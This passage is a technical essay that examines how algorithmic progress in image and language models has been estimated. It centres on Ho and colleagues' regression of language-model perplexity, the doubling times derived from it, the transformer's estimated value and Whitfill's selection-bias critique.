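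Compute-augmenting innovations outweighed data-augmenting ones by a factor of 11 between AlexNet and ResNet-50, a network from 2015, but only by about 7 between AlexNet and ViT-e, a much larger and more recent model. Erdil and Besiroglu find this consistent with the idea that growing budgets made compute-saving ideas less necessary. But their equation holds both rates of innovation constant, so the drop reflects the shape of the logistic curves rather than a change in what researchers worked on. The curves flatten as compute becomes plentiful, so further savings add less.

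Using ImageNet was a compromise, because newer benchmarks correspond better to practical uses of image recognition but nobody knows how the older models would score on them. Writing on LessWrong, the author called ImageNet a bad benchmark for evaluating vision models and said that they would have chosen differently with better data. Some techniques raise accuracy on ImageNet without making a network better at recognising images in general. The author pointed to experiments in which networks trained to withstand deliberately misleading images scored lower on ImageNet but did better on more diverse image collections after some further training. Researchers spent a decade tuning their methods to ImageNet, so they probably gained some accuracy that doesn't extend to other images, and the regression counts that gain as algorithmic progress.

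## A regression on language models

Training data varies far more among language models than among the ImageNet classifiers, and Ho and colleagues tried to estimate the effects of model size and data separately. They still used a model's publication date to represent algorithmic progress, but put the date into the Chinchilla law instead of a product of logistic curves.

### The dataset

The measure of performance is perplexity on three long-used collections of English text. Penn Treebank is mostly newspaper articles. WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 both come from Wikipedia and share the same test text, but WikiText-103 has a much larger vocabulary and training set.

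Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 models, mostly from published papers, and tested 25 themselves. The regression needs each model's perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data, and only 231 models had all four. These models date from 2012 to 2023, and the largest used more than 100 million times as much training compute as the smallest. A little under half are transformers. Most of the others are recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read.

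As in the ImageNet study, the main analysis uses at most three models from any one paper, a limit that removed about 50 more models. It also leaves out models that look up text in an external store, models that were shrunk after training, and models trained on the outputs of another model (distillation). Such models probably follow a different relation between size, data and loss.

### From the Chinchilla law to a doubling time

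In the Chinchilla law, loss has one penalty for a finite model and another for finite data. Ho and colleagues assume that progress makes a model behave as if it had more parameters and more data than it really has. Both of these effective quantities grow exponentially with the publication date $Y$:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{g_N (Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{g_D (Y-Y_0)}$$

Here $Y_0$ is a reference year, and $g_N$ and $g_D$ are yearly growth rates. Substituting these quantities into the law makes both penalties shrink over time:

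$$L = \frac{A\,e^{-\alpha_{\text{year}}(Y-Y_0)}}{N^{\alpha_{\text{param}}}} + \frac{B\,e^{-\beta_{\text{year}}(Y-Y_0)}}{D^{\beta_{\text{data}}}}$$

The growth rates are ratios of the coefficients, $g_N = \alpha_{\text{year}}/\alpha_{\text{param}}$ and $g_D = \beta_{\text{year}}/\beta_{\text{data}}$. The preferred equation has a separate $A$ and $B$ for each benchmark, because some texts are harder to predict than others, but uses the same growth rates and exponents for all three. It omits the irreducible loss term, which the data were too noisy to estimate precisely.

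Training compute is about $6ND$, so effective compute is $6N_{\text{eff}}D_{\text{eff}}$ and its growth rate is the sum of the other two. The published coefficients give

$$g_N + g_D = \frac{0.004}{0.068} + \frac{0.036}{0.040} \approx 0.06 + 0.90 = 0.96 \text{ per year}$$

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{0.96} \approx 0.72 \text{ years} \approx 8.7 \text{ months}$$

The paper's own figure, first published in March 2024, is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is the median over 100 resampled datasets. Ho and colleagues revised the estimate and widened the interval later that year. In the worked example, nearly all the progress comes from better use of data, whereas on ImageNet it came mostly from better use of compute.

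But that contrast is weak evidence about language models. The interval for $\alpha_{\text{year}}$ is −0.058 to 0.032 and the one for $\beta_{\text{year}}$ is −0.002 to 0.080, so either coefficient could be zero. Across resampled datasets, a high estimate of one tends to come with a low estimate of the other. The regression can therefore detect overall progress without showing whether researchers learned to make better use of parameters or of data. It also can't separate better use of data from better data, so both count as algorithmic progress. Finally, it assumes that a model's compute budget is unrelated to any algorithmic strengths the dataset doesn't record. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) disputes this assumption.

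Adding the two growth rates treats a gain in data efficiency as equal to the same gain in compute, and Ho and colleagues checked this numerically. They calculated how much the loss falls when a developer doubles the compute budget and splits it optimally between parameters and data, then how long algorithmic progress takes to lower the loss by the same amount. The median was 8.6 months, close to the 8.4 months from adding the rates. The algebra nearly guarantees this agreement, because at the optimal split 1% more parameters and 1% more data lower the loss equally. The check therefore confirms the formula only for well-balanced models, and many of the real ones were far from balanced. The ratio of data to parameters in the dataset spans more than five orders of magnitude, and better use of data would have done little for a model that was mainly too small.

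### How much compute matters in the fitted equation

The estimated doubling time depends on how much the loss falls when a developer adds compute. If the regression understates that effect, a given yearly fall in loss looks like a larger gain in effective compute, and the estimated doubling time is too short.

Ho and colleagues describe the fitted loss as falling roughly with the twentieth root of compute, close to what an older scaling law from OpenAI found. At the best split of the budget, though, the published coefficients imply an exponent of

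$$\frac{0.068 \times 0.040}{0.068 + 0.040} \approx 0.025$$

which is the fortieth root. Doubling the compute then lowers the loss by only 1.7%. Under the Chinchilla law, doubling the compute behind a model with a loss of 2.58 lowers it by about 3.5%.

The paper attributes the gap between its exponents and Chinchilla's to the range of the data. About 80% of the models with known compute used between $4 \times 10^{17}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP, and over much of that range the competing scaling laws have similar slopes. Adding an irreducible loss to the equation left the exponents almost unchanged and gave a doubling time of 8.8 months. But the fitted irreducible loss for WikiText-103 was zero, which would mean that a good enough model could predict Wikipedia perfectly. Because the regression can't identify the irreducible loss, it is a poor guide to how quickly compute brings a model's loss down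 towards that limit.

### Choosing among 90 versions

Nobody knows the right form of the equation, so Ho and colleagues compared 15 forms. Some have separate rates of progress or separate exponents for each benchmark. Others allow progress only in the use of parameters or only in the use of data, and some let the exponents change. The researchers fitted each form with six strengths of regularisation, which made 90 versions. Regularisation penalises large coefficients and works much like the priors in the ImageNet study.

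They ranked the versions by leave-one-out cross-validation, which goes as follows:

1. Remove one language model from the dataset.
2. Fit the equation to all the others.
3. Predict the loss of the model left out, and square the error.
4. Repeat for every model and average the squared errors.

This favours equations that predict new cases over ones that only fit the old ones. The table gives the lowest average error for seven of the forms.

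| Form | Where progress enters | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Model 7 | Parameters and data, same rates for all benchmarks | 0.0486 |
| Model 10 | Parameters and data, separate rates for each benchmark | 0.0485 |
| Model 8 | Data only | 0.0487 |
| Model 9 | Parameters only | 0.0493 |
| Model 15 | Parameters and data, plus changing exponents | 0.0486 |
| Model 14 | Changing exponents only | 0.0630 |
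| Model 16 | Nowhere | 0.0631 |

Model 10 came first by 0.0001. Ho and colleagues preferred model 7 because it does essentially as well with fewer parameters and yields one rate of progress instead of three. The choice looks reasonable. The equation that leaves out progress predicts much worse, which is the clearest result in the table, so something besides the size of models and datasets improved between 2012 and 2023. Cross-validation can't show what improved, because models 8 and 9 rest on opposite assumptions about it and predict almost equally well.

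An average squared error of 0.0486 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.22 in the loss, or about 25% in perplexity. According to the paper, a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by around 10%. The equation's error for a typical language model is therefore equivalent to about two years of progress, and the trend is visible only because the data include many models.

Combining the doubling times from the ten best versions gives a median of 7.8 months and a 95% interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Judging by the published errors, these ten cover only five of the 15 forms, because the same form can appear several times with different regularisation.

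### Two forms that did badly

Models 14 and 15 test the assumption that innovations shift the curve of performance against compute without changing its slope. Model 14, which allows only the slope to change, predicts about as badly as a model that assumes no algorithmic progress. When model 15 allows both the shift and the slope to change, the shift accounts for most of the progress. Ho and colleagues conclude that changes in slope have been negligible.

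The test may have been too weak to detect changes in the exponents. In the paper's equation, each exponent changes in proportion to the logarithm of the year. If that means the calendar year, the logarithm rises only from 7.607 to 7.612 between 2012 and 2023. The exponents could then change noticeably only if the coefficient in front were very large, which regularisation discourages. The small training runs by Gundlach and colleagues are better evidence on this point, and they suggest that the transformer did change the slope.

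The researchers also tried an equation in which loss depends only on the date and total compute. It gave doubling times of one to five months, but they rejected it as unrealistic because it predicts the same loss for a trillion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens as for a one-parameter model trained on $10^{24}$ tokens. They added that its predictions were far worse than those of any other form, which was true in the first version of the paper, where its error was 0.72. After corrections to the dataset, Ho and colleagues list an error of 0.055, which is lower than for either of the equations that leave out algorithmic progress. The case against the short doubling times now rests on the argument about the balance between parameters and training data, which is a good argument but not a finding from the dataset.

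### Checks on the doubling time

Ho and colleagues repeated the estimate with several other changes to the method. The table lists the results from the first version of the paper.

| Change to the preferred method | Median (months) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 4.5–14.3 |
| Add an irreducible loss | 8.8 | 4.2–18.7 |
| Keep all models from each paper and model their similarity | 8.1 | 2.9–13.8 |
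| Adjust for vocabulary size | 8.0 | 4.0–17.1 |
| Count repeated passes, known cases only | 3.5 | 1.4–20.9 |
| Count repeated passes, assume one where unknown | 9.1 | 4.8–16.9 |

Most of the medians are close together. Their agreement is less reassuring because they share a dataset, and an error in it would affect them all. A direct comparison of models with similar perplexity also gave halving times of 6 to 15 months, but it drew on the same dataset.

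The last two rows concern repeated passes over the training set. These passes add to training compute, but the preferred equation leaves them out because its $D$ is the number of tokens in the training set. Many early models made many passes over a small training set, some 100 or more, and a model that makes 100 passes uses 100 times the compute that $6ND$ gives for one. If newer models improved partly by making more passes, the estimate of algorithmic progress would include that improvement even though it came from extra compute.

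Replacing $D$ with the number of tokens processed should fix this, but the number of passes was unknown for around 90 models. Leaving those models out cuts the median to 3.5 months, while keeping them and assuming a single pass raises it to 9.1 months. The result evidently depends more on which models stay in the dataset than on the definition of training data. A variant that gives each successive pass less weight shows the same pattern, with medians of 5.7 and 9.2 months.

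### Did the pace change?

The preferred equation assumes a constant rate of algorithmic progress, as the ImageNet regression did. To check whether the rate changed, Ho and colleagues allowed one rate before a cut-off year and another after it, trying cut-offs from 2016 to 2020.

Progress was faster after every cut-off. The difference was very pronounced for 2017 and usually marginal for the other years. The 2017 jump is weak evidence that the transformer, which appeared that year, sped up progress. Data from before 2017 are sparse, so the estimate for the earlier period rests on few models, and a real acceleration should also have shown up clearly with a cut-off a year earlier or later. The researchers see no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up and say that the test lacks the power to rule out a smaller one. The test also gives no sign that progress slowed after the transformer arrived.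 The assumption of a constant rate therefore stands, mostly because there is little evidence against it, and the researchers' extrapolation of a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023 depends on it.

### What the transformer was worth

A regression over many years can't isolate most single innovations. The transformer is an exception because the dataset contains 103 transformers and 127 other models. Ho and colleagues multiplied the predicted loss of every transformer by a constant between 0 and 1 and estimated that constant in the regression. They found that the transformer lowers the loss by 4.6%, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 7.0%.

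To convert this into a compute-equivalent gain, they predicted the loss of a transformer and of another model with the same parameters and data. They then calculated how much smaller the transformer's parameters and data could be before its loss matched the other model's. The median gain was a factor of 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. At a doubling every 8.4 months, that equals about two years of progress, with an interval of just over one year to nearly four.

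The small exponent on compute explains how a cut of 4.6% becomes a factor of 7. If loss falls with the fortieth root of compute, then an older design would need

$$\left(\frac{1}{1 - 0.046}\right)^{40} \approx 6.6$$

times the compute to catch up. Under the Chinchilla law, cutting a loss of 2.58 by the same 4.6% would be worth a factor of only about 2.5. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the weakest part of the fitted equation.

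The gain is 7.2 at a budget of $10^{25}$ FLOP and 6.6 at $10^{22}$. These figures are close because the equation cuts the transformer's loss by the same proportion at every budget, so they aren't evidence that its advantage hardly depends on scale. The researchers also didn't adjust for the length of text each model could use. Transformers handle long texts better than recurrent networks do, so a test with longer passages would probably have shown a larger gain.

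Separating out the transformer should leave less progress for everything else to explain. The published coefficients of the modified equation show the reverse:

$$\frac{-0.035}{0.079} + \frac{0.055}{0.029} \approx 1.45 \text{ per year}$$

This is a doubling every 5.7 months, faster than before. The data probably can't support this many coefficients, since the negative first term would mean that models made worse use of their parameters each year. When Ho and colleagues instead refitted the original equation to the non-transformers alone, they got a doubling time of 8.8 months, with an interval of −30.6 to 34.8, where a negative doubling time means that efficiency fell. This interval is too wide to show how fast the field would have moved without the transformer.

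In the revised paper, Ho and colleagues estimate the transformer's gain as a factor of 9.6, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. Three of the other forms gave notably larger gains. A gain of several times is well supported within this framework, but the data do little to determine whether it is nearer 4 or 30.

### What Chinchilla scaling was worth

The Chinchilla law was itself an innovation, because developers could use it to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. The earlier scaling law, which Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020, favoured bigger models trained on relatively little data. GPT-3 had only about 1.7 training tokens per parameter, and PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, had 1.44.

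Ho and colleagues calculated the gain from the better split separately from the regression. They found the lowest loss that the older scaling law allows for a given compute budget, then divided that budget by the compute needed to reach the same loss under the Chinchilla law. The gain grows with the budget, from a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2 to 4 at the scale of PaLM. Epoch AI's summary of the work equates the gain with 8 to 16 months of algorithmic progress.

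In the revised paper, Ho and colleagues give much smaller gains, a factor of 1.25 at GPT-2's scale and 1.6 at PaLM's. These would be worth only about three to five months at the eight-month rate. The revisions they describe are corrections to the dataset of language models and a new way of combining the forms of the equation, but neither is part of this calculation.

A simpler check uses only the Chinchilla law. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and roughly 300 billion tokens give a reducible loss of 0.06 + 0.25 = 0.31. According to the law, a developer could have reached this loss with about a third of GPT-3's compute by splitting the budget optimally between parameters and tokens. The same calculation for PaLM gives a gain of a little under fourfold. These results fit the first version of the paper better than the second. They measure something slightly different, since they start from what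 developers actually did rather than what the older law recommended, but that is arguably the better starting point for estimating how much compute the discovery saved.

### Tokenization and context length

Perplexity is measured per token, so it depends on how a model divides text into tokens. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 9.2 with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and 12.5 with one of 268,000, though it has learned nothing in either case. In one recurrent network from before GPT-2, switching from whole words to pieces of words cut perplexity by about 30% with no other change to the design, which equals more than three years of progress at 10% a year. If many developers made the switch during the period, the regression's estimate of algorithmic progress would include this change of units.

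Ho and colleagues tested for this by adding a term for the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The median doubling time became 8.0 months, and the equation predicted no better than before. They explain that most models tested on the same benchmark have vocabularies of similar size, typically about 10,000 tokens for Penn Treebank, 22,000 for WikiText-2 and 268,000 for WikiText-103. Because the preferred equation already has separate constants for each benchmark, the new term adds little. The similarity in size also limits how much vocabulary could distort the results, since few models can have gained from an unusual one.

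Other details of testing could matter as much. Undoing some odd formatting in WikiText-103 improved perplexity by about 10%. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model cut its perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. Better data counts as progress here, but part of this gain comes from training on the same kind of text as the test. Ho and colleagues reviewed their dataset and found that roughly one model in eight had trained on the test text itself. Keeping only models that had trained on a benchmark's training text but not its test text moved the revised median from 6.1 months to 5.7, so this problem doesn't seem to explain the result.

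Context length, the amount of preceding text that a model can use, is harder to dismiss. A model predicts the next word better with more of the article as input, and context lengths grew over the period, but the regression doesn't adjust for this. Using published relations between context length and loss, Ho and colleagues estimate that the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts may have been 10% to 60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress.

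Whether this is a flaw depends on what one wants to measure. Longer contexts required real inventions, and a model that can use a whole article is more capable than one that sees only a paragraph. But someone who wants to know how efficiently models learn from a fixed amount of compute might prefer to leave this gain out. If the measured trend includes the whole gain, removing it would lengthen the doubling time from 8.4 months to between 9 and 21 months.

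## Why the uncertainty intervals are so wide

Ho and colleagues gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months when they first released their language-model study in March 2024. In the version for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that December, they gave a wider interval of 2 to 22 months, even though it was only a 90% interval. Ho's February 2026 post for Epoch AI lists the study's result as a threefold efficiency gain per year, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times.

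The last two intervals are the same range in different units. Doubling every two months is a yearly factor of $2^6 = 64$, and doubling every 22 months is a yearly factor of $2^{12/22} \approx 1.5$. The 95% label in the 2026 post therefore looks like a mistake. It may come from the conference paper, which labels the range as 90% in the abstract but 95% in one passage of the main text. A footnote in the paper gives a wider 95% range of 0.9 to 24.6 months, which corresponds to yearly factors of about 10,000 to 1.4.

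| Version | Estimate | Median (months) | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Preferred equation | 8.4 | – | 4.5–14.3 |
| March 2024 | Several equations pooled | 7.8 | – | 1.5–17.6 |
| December 2024 | Preferred equation | 6.1 | 3.3–11.3 | 2.4–14.8 |
| December 2024 | Several equations pooled | 7.5 | 1.7–22.5 | 0.9–24.6 |

Much of the apparent widening comes from the abstract quoting a different estimate. The March abstract used the preferred equation, and the December abstract used the pooled estimate. The first version already included an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, so the change between abstracts doesn't mean that the researchers had lost confidence. Ho and colleagues' online summary still gave the narrower 5 to 14 months in May 2026.

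### What changed in the revision

Ho and colleagues reviewed the dataset a second time, corrected the errors they found, and changed how they pooled the equations. The pool now contains nearly every form of the equation once, at whichever regularisation strength predicts best, instead of the ten best combinations of form and strength. This represents the uncertainty about the right equation more fairly, but forms that predict poorly now also affect the width of the interval.

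The corrections to the data also had a large effect. They lowered the preferred equation's median from 8.4 months to 6.1, which raises the yearly factor from 2.7 to 3.9. The medians from the checks on that equation fell too. Adding an irreducible loss now gives 5.4 months instead of 8.8, adjusting for vocabulary size gives 5.5 instead of 8.0, and keeping every model from each paper gives 4.5 instead of 8.1. The new medians lie inside the old intervals, as the researchers point out, but none is still close to eight months.

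In a note to his 2026 table, Ho attributes the wider interval to the updated data and says that the central estimate stayed the same. The pooled median did stay roughly the same, but the preferred equation's estimate changed. Ho adds that Parker Whitfill, who later wrote a critique of the study, had found a bug in its code that didn't change the numbers very much.

The revised paper adds a direct comparison of models with similar perplexity. It gives halving times of 11.7 months for matching Megatron-LM and 16.6 months for matching ALiBi, two earlier language models. Both are outside the preferred equation's 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months and well inside the pooled interval. This is a weak test because each figure is based on so few models, but it favours quoting the wider interval.

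### Nine years of compounding

A range of a few months in the doubling time becomes enormous over the nine years from 2014 to 2023.

| Doubling time | Yearly factor | Gain over nine years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 64 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| 5 months | 5.3 | 3 million |
| 7.5 months | 3.0 | 22,000 |
| 14 months | 1.8 | 200 |
| 22 months | 1.5 | 30 |

Even the narrow interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time of required compute implies total gains that differ by a factor of about 15,000. Ho and colleagues publish a gain of 22,000 for the period, but they report that no gain that large, or even of 10,000, appears anywhere in their dataset. They wouldn't expect one, because early researchers are unlikely to have trained language models with so much compute that the requirement could later fall by that factor.

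The fast end of the wide interval can't be the rate for the whole period. At a doubling every two months, a result that took $4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP in 2014 would take about 22 additions and multiplications in 2023. That is only enough to train a model with three or four parameters on a single token of text. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fastest rates and say they include them for transparency.

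The slow end is harder to rule out. A doubling every 22 months is barely faster than Moore's law, and the 95% interval extends to 24.6 months, which is slightly slower. The paper's claim that progress was substantially faster than Moore's law fairly describes the central estimate, but the interval is too wide to establish it.

### Compute and time rise together

As in the ImageNet study, better algorithms and bigger budgets arrived over the same years, a problem that statisticians call collinearity. A simplified equation shows how it widens the interval. Suppose that loss depends only on compute $C$ and the date $Y$:

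$$\ln L = \text{constant} - b \ln C - sY$$

The exponent $b$ measures how much compute helps, and $s$ is the yearly fall in log loss from better algorithms. Algorithmic progress, measured in compute, is $g = s/b$. If $\ln C$ grows by $k$ each year, the log loss falls by a total of $t = bk + s$ a year. Substituting for $s$ gives

$$g = \frac{t}{b} - k$$

The data determine the total $t$ fairly well, because it is the slope of loss plotted against time. The exponent $b$ is harder to estimate, because only models that used more or less compute than was usual for their date provide information about it.

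The first version's coefficients imply that $b$ is 0.025. With progress of 0.96 a year and compute doubling every six months ($k = 1.39$), the total $t$ is 0.059. If $b$ is really 0.020, the same total implies progress of 1.55 a year, a doubling every 5.4 months. If $b$ is 0.030, progress is only 0.57 a year, a doubling every 14.6 months. An error of 20% in either direction therefore produces nearly the whole original interval. If $b$ were 0.042, there would be no algorithmic progress. The published 95% intervals for the exponents on parameters and data both span nearly a factor of three, so errors of 20% are easily possible. Errors in the separate coefficients partly cancel, which keeps the estimated doubling time from varying even more.

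### Progress in parameters or in data

Models with more parameters usually train on more data, which also makes it hard for the regression to separate the two effects within the compute term. This helps explain why neither yearly trend was statistically significant by itself in the first version, though their combined effect on compute was.

Two fits from that version divide progress differently between the two trends. The preferred equation implies that effective parameters grew by 0.06 a year and effective data by 0.90, a total of 0.96. When Ho and colleagues instead kept all the models from each paper and allowed for their similarity, the coefficients implied 0.34 and 0.52, a total of 0.86. The share of progress due to data fell from 94% to 60%, while the total fell by about a tenth. In his post for Epoch AI, Ho says that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes attributed most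 of the progress to parameters instead, though he found the overall rate much more stable than the split.

With the corrected dataset, the 90% interval for the data trend is entirely above zero (0.017 to 0.082), while the interval for the parameter trend still includes zero. This is modest evidence that models came to need less data.

### What a negative doubling time means

In the first version, the fit to non-transformers alone gave a 95% interval of −30.6 to 34.8 months for the doubling time. The doubling time is $\ln 2$ divided by the growth rate, so it rises without limit as the growth rate falls towards zero, then jumps to a huge negative number once the growth rate becomes negative. The interval can't be read as an ordinary range centred near zero, because a doubling time of zero would mean infinitely fast progress.

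A doubling time of 34.8 months means growth of 27% a year, and one of −30.6 months means a decline of 24% a year. Doubling times closer to zero mean faster change, so the interval from −30.6 to 34.8 months, taken literally, excludes slow progress, stagnation and slow decline but includes efficiency doubling or halving within a week. This comes from sorting the resampled results by doubling time before cutting off the ends. Sorting them by growth rate and converting afterwards would have kept similar growth rates together.

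A negative bound means only that efficiency falls in some of the resampled datasets. Correcting the data did not help, since the 90% interval for the non-transformers became −11.7 to 8.0 months.

In the revised paper, a fit that includes transformers also has a negative bound. Ho and colleagues again replaced training set size with the number of tokens processed, assuming a single pass where a paper didn't report the number. The estimate was 9.1 months in the first version, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 16.9, and is 1.7 months in the revised one, with an interval of −7.3 to 20.2. They suspect that the single-pass assumption caused the negative bound, since it disappears when they drop the models with unknown passes. That is plausible, but the first version made the same assumption, and its entirely positive interval gave no sign of a problem.

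### When labs choose compute to suit their algorithms

All these intervals come from resampling one dataset. Resampling can't reveal an error that affects the whole dataset, and in August 2025 Whitfill argued that this dataset has such an error.

Whitfill objects that the equation uses a model's date as the only measure of its algorithms. This implies that everyone has equally good algorithms at any given time. He finds that hard to believe, since it rules out one AI company being ahead of another, or companies being ahead of universities. A lab can test its methods in small experiments before deciding how large a training run to pay for. Its compute budget then depends on the quality of its algorithms, which the dataset doesn't record.

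To see the effect, Whitfill simplifies the equation by supposing that the model is so large that only data limits it, and that there is no irreducible loss. He adds a term, $\varepsilon$, for how much better a lab's algorithms are than the average for their date:

$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - \beta_{\text{year}}(Y - Y_0) - \beta\varepsilon$$

There is no data on $\varepsilon$, so the regression omits the last term of the equation. This does no harm if $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to the size of the dataset, $D$. But if the labs with better algorithms also use more data, losses will be low wherever $D$ is large, and the regression will attribute the algorithms' effect to the data. Economists call this omitted-variable bias.

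Let $k$ be the yearly growth of $\ln D$, and let $V$ be the variance of $\ln D$ around that trend. The bias depends on $m = \text{Cov}(\ln D, \varepsilon)/V$, which is positive if labs with better algorithms use more data and negative if they use less. With hats for the values that the regression would find in an unlimited sample, Whitfill's results reduce to

$$\hat\beta = \beta(1 + m), \qquad \hat\beta_{\text{year}} = \beta_{\text{year}} - \beta m k$$

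If the true rate of progress is $g = \beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$, the regression finds

$$\hat g = \frac{g - mk}{1 + m}$$

The estimate is too low when $m$ is positive and too high when $m$ is negative. This rule assumes that datasets grew, more data lowers the loss, and algorithms improved, all of which are easy to accept. It also requires $m$ to be above −1, so that the estimated benefit of more data stays positive.

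Whitfill gives an argument for each sign of $m$, though neither is a measurement. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, which would make $m$ positive and the published rate of progress too slow. But a company with much better algorithms may be able to release the leading model with a modest amount of data, and if it only cares about leading, it has no reason to pay for more. Its rival would need a huge dataset to come close, which would make $m$ negative and the published rate too fast. A positive $m$ seems at least as plausible, because the dataset mixes company models with academic ones, and academics usually have smaller budgets and perhaps weaker methods.

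Whitfill used a simulation to gauge the size of the bias. It goes as follows:

1. Take the real dataset sizes and publication dates from Ho and colleagues' data.
2. Assume a true $\beta$ of 0.37 and true progress of 45% a year, about half the published rate for data.
3. Generate random values of $\varepsilon$ that have a chosen correlation with $\ln D$ but none with the date.
4. Calculate each model's loss, fit the regression without $\varepsilon$, and repeat 1,000 times for each correlation.

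When the true rate is 45% a year, the regression gives 16.5% with a correlation of 0.5 and 93% with a correlation of −0.5. These are logarithmic rates, so the true doubling time is about 18 months and the two estimates are 50 months and 9 months. The formula gives both results if datasets grow about 2.6-fold a year and $m$ is about 0.25 in either direction. A 25% error in the exponent can therefore double the estimated rate or cut it by nearly two-thirds. Whitfill warns against taking the exact figures too seriously because they depend on how much he let algorithms vary between labs. The 93% is close to the 90% that the first version's coefficients imply for data, so the published result is what one would expect from much slower progress and a moderate negative correlation, though faster progress and a positive correlation could also produce it.

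### The claim of a ninefold overstatement

To judge the real bias, Whitfill compares the regression with experiments in which researchers trained many models with the same algorithms and varied only their size and data. Selection can't affect the exponent in such experiments. He puts the experimental exponent on data at around 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04. Since the rate of progress is $\beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$, raising $\beta$ ninefold would cut the rate to a ninth, and effective data would double about every seven years instead of every nine months.

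The 0.37 comes from a later refit of the data that Hoffmann and colleagues used for the Chinchilla law; their original figure was 0.28. According to Epoch AI's *All articles*, an index of the organisation's work, the original estimates had problems and the refit fits the data better. With 0.28, the overstatement would be sevenfold.

Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first-pass estimate and says that the two exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection. His own derivation gives a further reason for doubt. The first-pass calculation corrects $\beta$ but leaves $\beta_{\text{year}}$ alone, whereas the derivation shows that selection biases both. For selection to turn 0.37 into 0.04, $m$ would have to be −0.89. Correcting the year coefficient as well gives

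$$\beta_{\text{year}} = 0.036 - 0.33k$$

The true rate of progress would be negative if datasets grew by more than about 12% a year. The simulation's results suggest they grew by about 160%, which would make the rate −0.75 a year, meaning that language models lost about half their data efficiency every year. That is absurd, so selection can't be the main reason for the gap between 0.04 and 0.37, at least in Whitfill's simplified equation.

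Part of the gap arises because the exponents belong to different formulas. In the Chinchilla law, the exponent of 0.37 or 0.28 describes how fast one penalty shrinks while the irreducible loss stays constant. The preferred regression has no irreducible loss, so its exponents describe the fall in the whole loss, which is slower. It is fairer to compare how fast the total loss falls as compute grows. Under the original Chinchilla law with the best split of the budget, that rate is equivalent to an exponent on compute of about 0.086 at $4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP and about 0.032 at $10^{22}$ FLOP. The regression's coefficients imply 0.025 in the first version and 0.022 in the revised one. The regression still seems to understate the effect of compute, but by a factor between about 1.3 and 4 instead of nine.

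Most of the regression's models lie between those two budgets. Ho and colleagues' explanation, that the competing scaling laws have similar slopes in this range, accounts for the regression's failure to recover Chinchilla's exponents. But it doesn't explain why the regression's slope is lower than Chinchilla's throughout the range and also lower than the older law's, which has an exponent of about 0.048. Selection could account for some of the difference, as could errors in the recorded sizes of models and datasets, which tend to flatten a fitted slope. The comparison is also rough, because the experiments used different text and tokens from the benchmarks in the regression.

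The slope seems too low, so the comparison lends some support to Whitfill's suspicion that the published rate is too fast. But it doesn't reliably show how large the correction should be. Doubling $b$ in the simplified equation above would remove the estimated progress altogether, and zero progress is very hard to believe given the retraining experiments on images and the direct comparisons of language models.

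In his post for Epoch AI, Ho calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. He still thinks that efficiency improves several-fold a year, partly because different methods give similar answers. But Whitfill says that the problem applies to almost every estimate that compares models which labs chose to train, so several methods could share the same bias, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it would usually be.

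He suggests two ways around it. One is to find what economists call an instrument, which here means something that changed how much compute labs used without changing their algorithms. A chip shortage that hit some labs harder than others might work, if it didn't also affect their research. The other is to run experiments in which the researcher decides how much compute each algorithm gets, so that the allocation doesn't depend on a lab's commercial plans.

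## Dividing progress between algorithms and scale

A doubling time measures how fast algorithms improved, but their share of AI progress also depends on how fast compute and data grew. Earlier work on other kinds of software suggested that algorithms and hardware made roughly comparable contributions. Erdil and Besiroglu cite Katja Grace's 2013 survey of six areas of computing, where gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. They also cite an analysis of chess programs, where hardware mattered about twice as much as software.

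### Two causes and two orders

For some programs, researchers can test old software on new machines and new software on old ones. Ho and colleagues describe how Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) did this with SAT solvers, which look for a way to satisfy many logical conditions at once. Solvers from 2019 running on hardware from 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s running on hardware from 2019. Such combinations are rare among neural networks, so Epoch's researchers used fitted equations to predict how the combinations would perform.

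Take the earlier ImageNet example, in which the number inside the compute bracket is 1 and the data term is 0.86. Suppose a second classifier comes six years later and uses 100 times the compute, and ignore the small change in the data term. The equation predicts these accuracies:

| | 2012 algorithms | 2018 algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Original compute | 62.9% | 75.3% |
| 100 times the compute | 72.8% | 80.4% |

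The total gain in accuracy is 17.5 percentage points. If compute is counted first, it adds 9.9 points and better algorithms add the remaining 7.6, or 43% of the gain. If algorithms are counted first, they add 12.4 points, or 71%, and compute adds 5.1. Whichever is counted first adds more because the S-shaped curve flattens as accuracy rises. In a linear equation, each would add the same amount in either order.

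The Shapley value averages each cause's contribution over all the possible orders. Algorithms get (7.6 + 12.4)/2 = 10.0 points, or 57%, and compute gets 7.5 points, or 43%. Three causes have six possible orders, and four have 24. Erdil and Besiroglu chose this method because it is the only one that satisfies certain reasonable conditions. For example, the shares must add up to the whole gain, and causes with identical effects must get identical shares.

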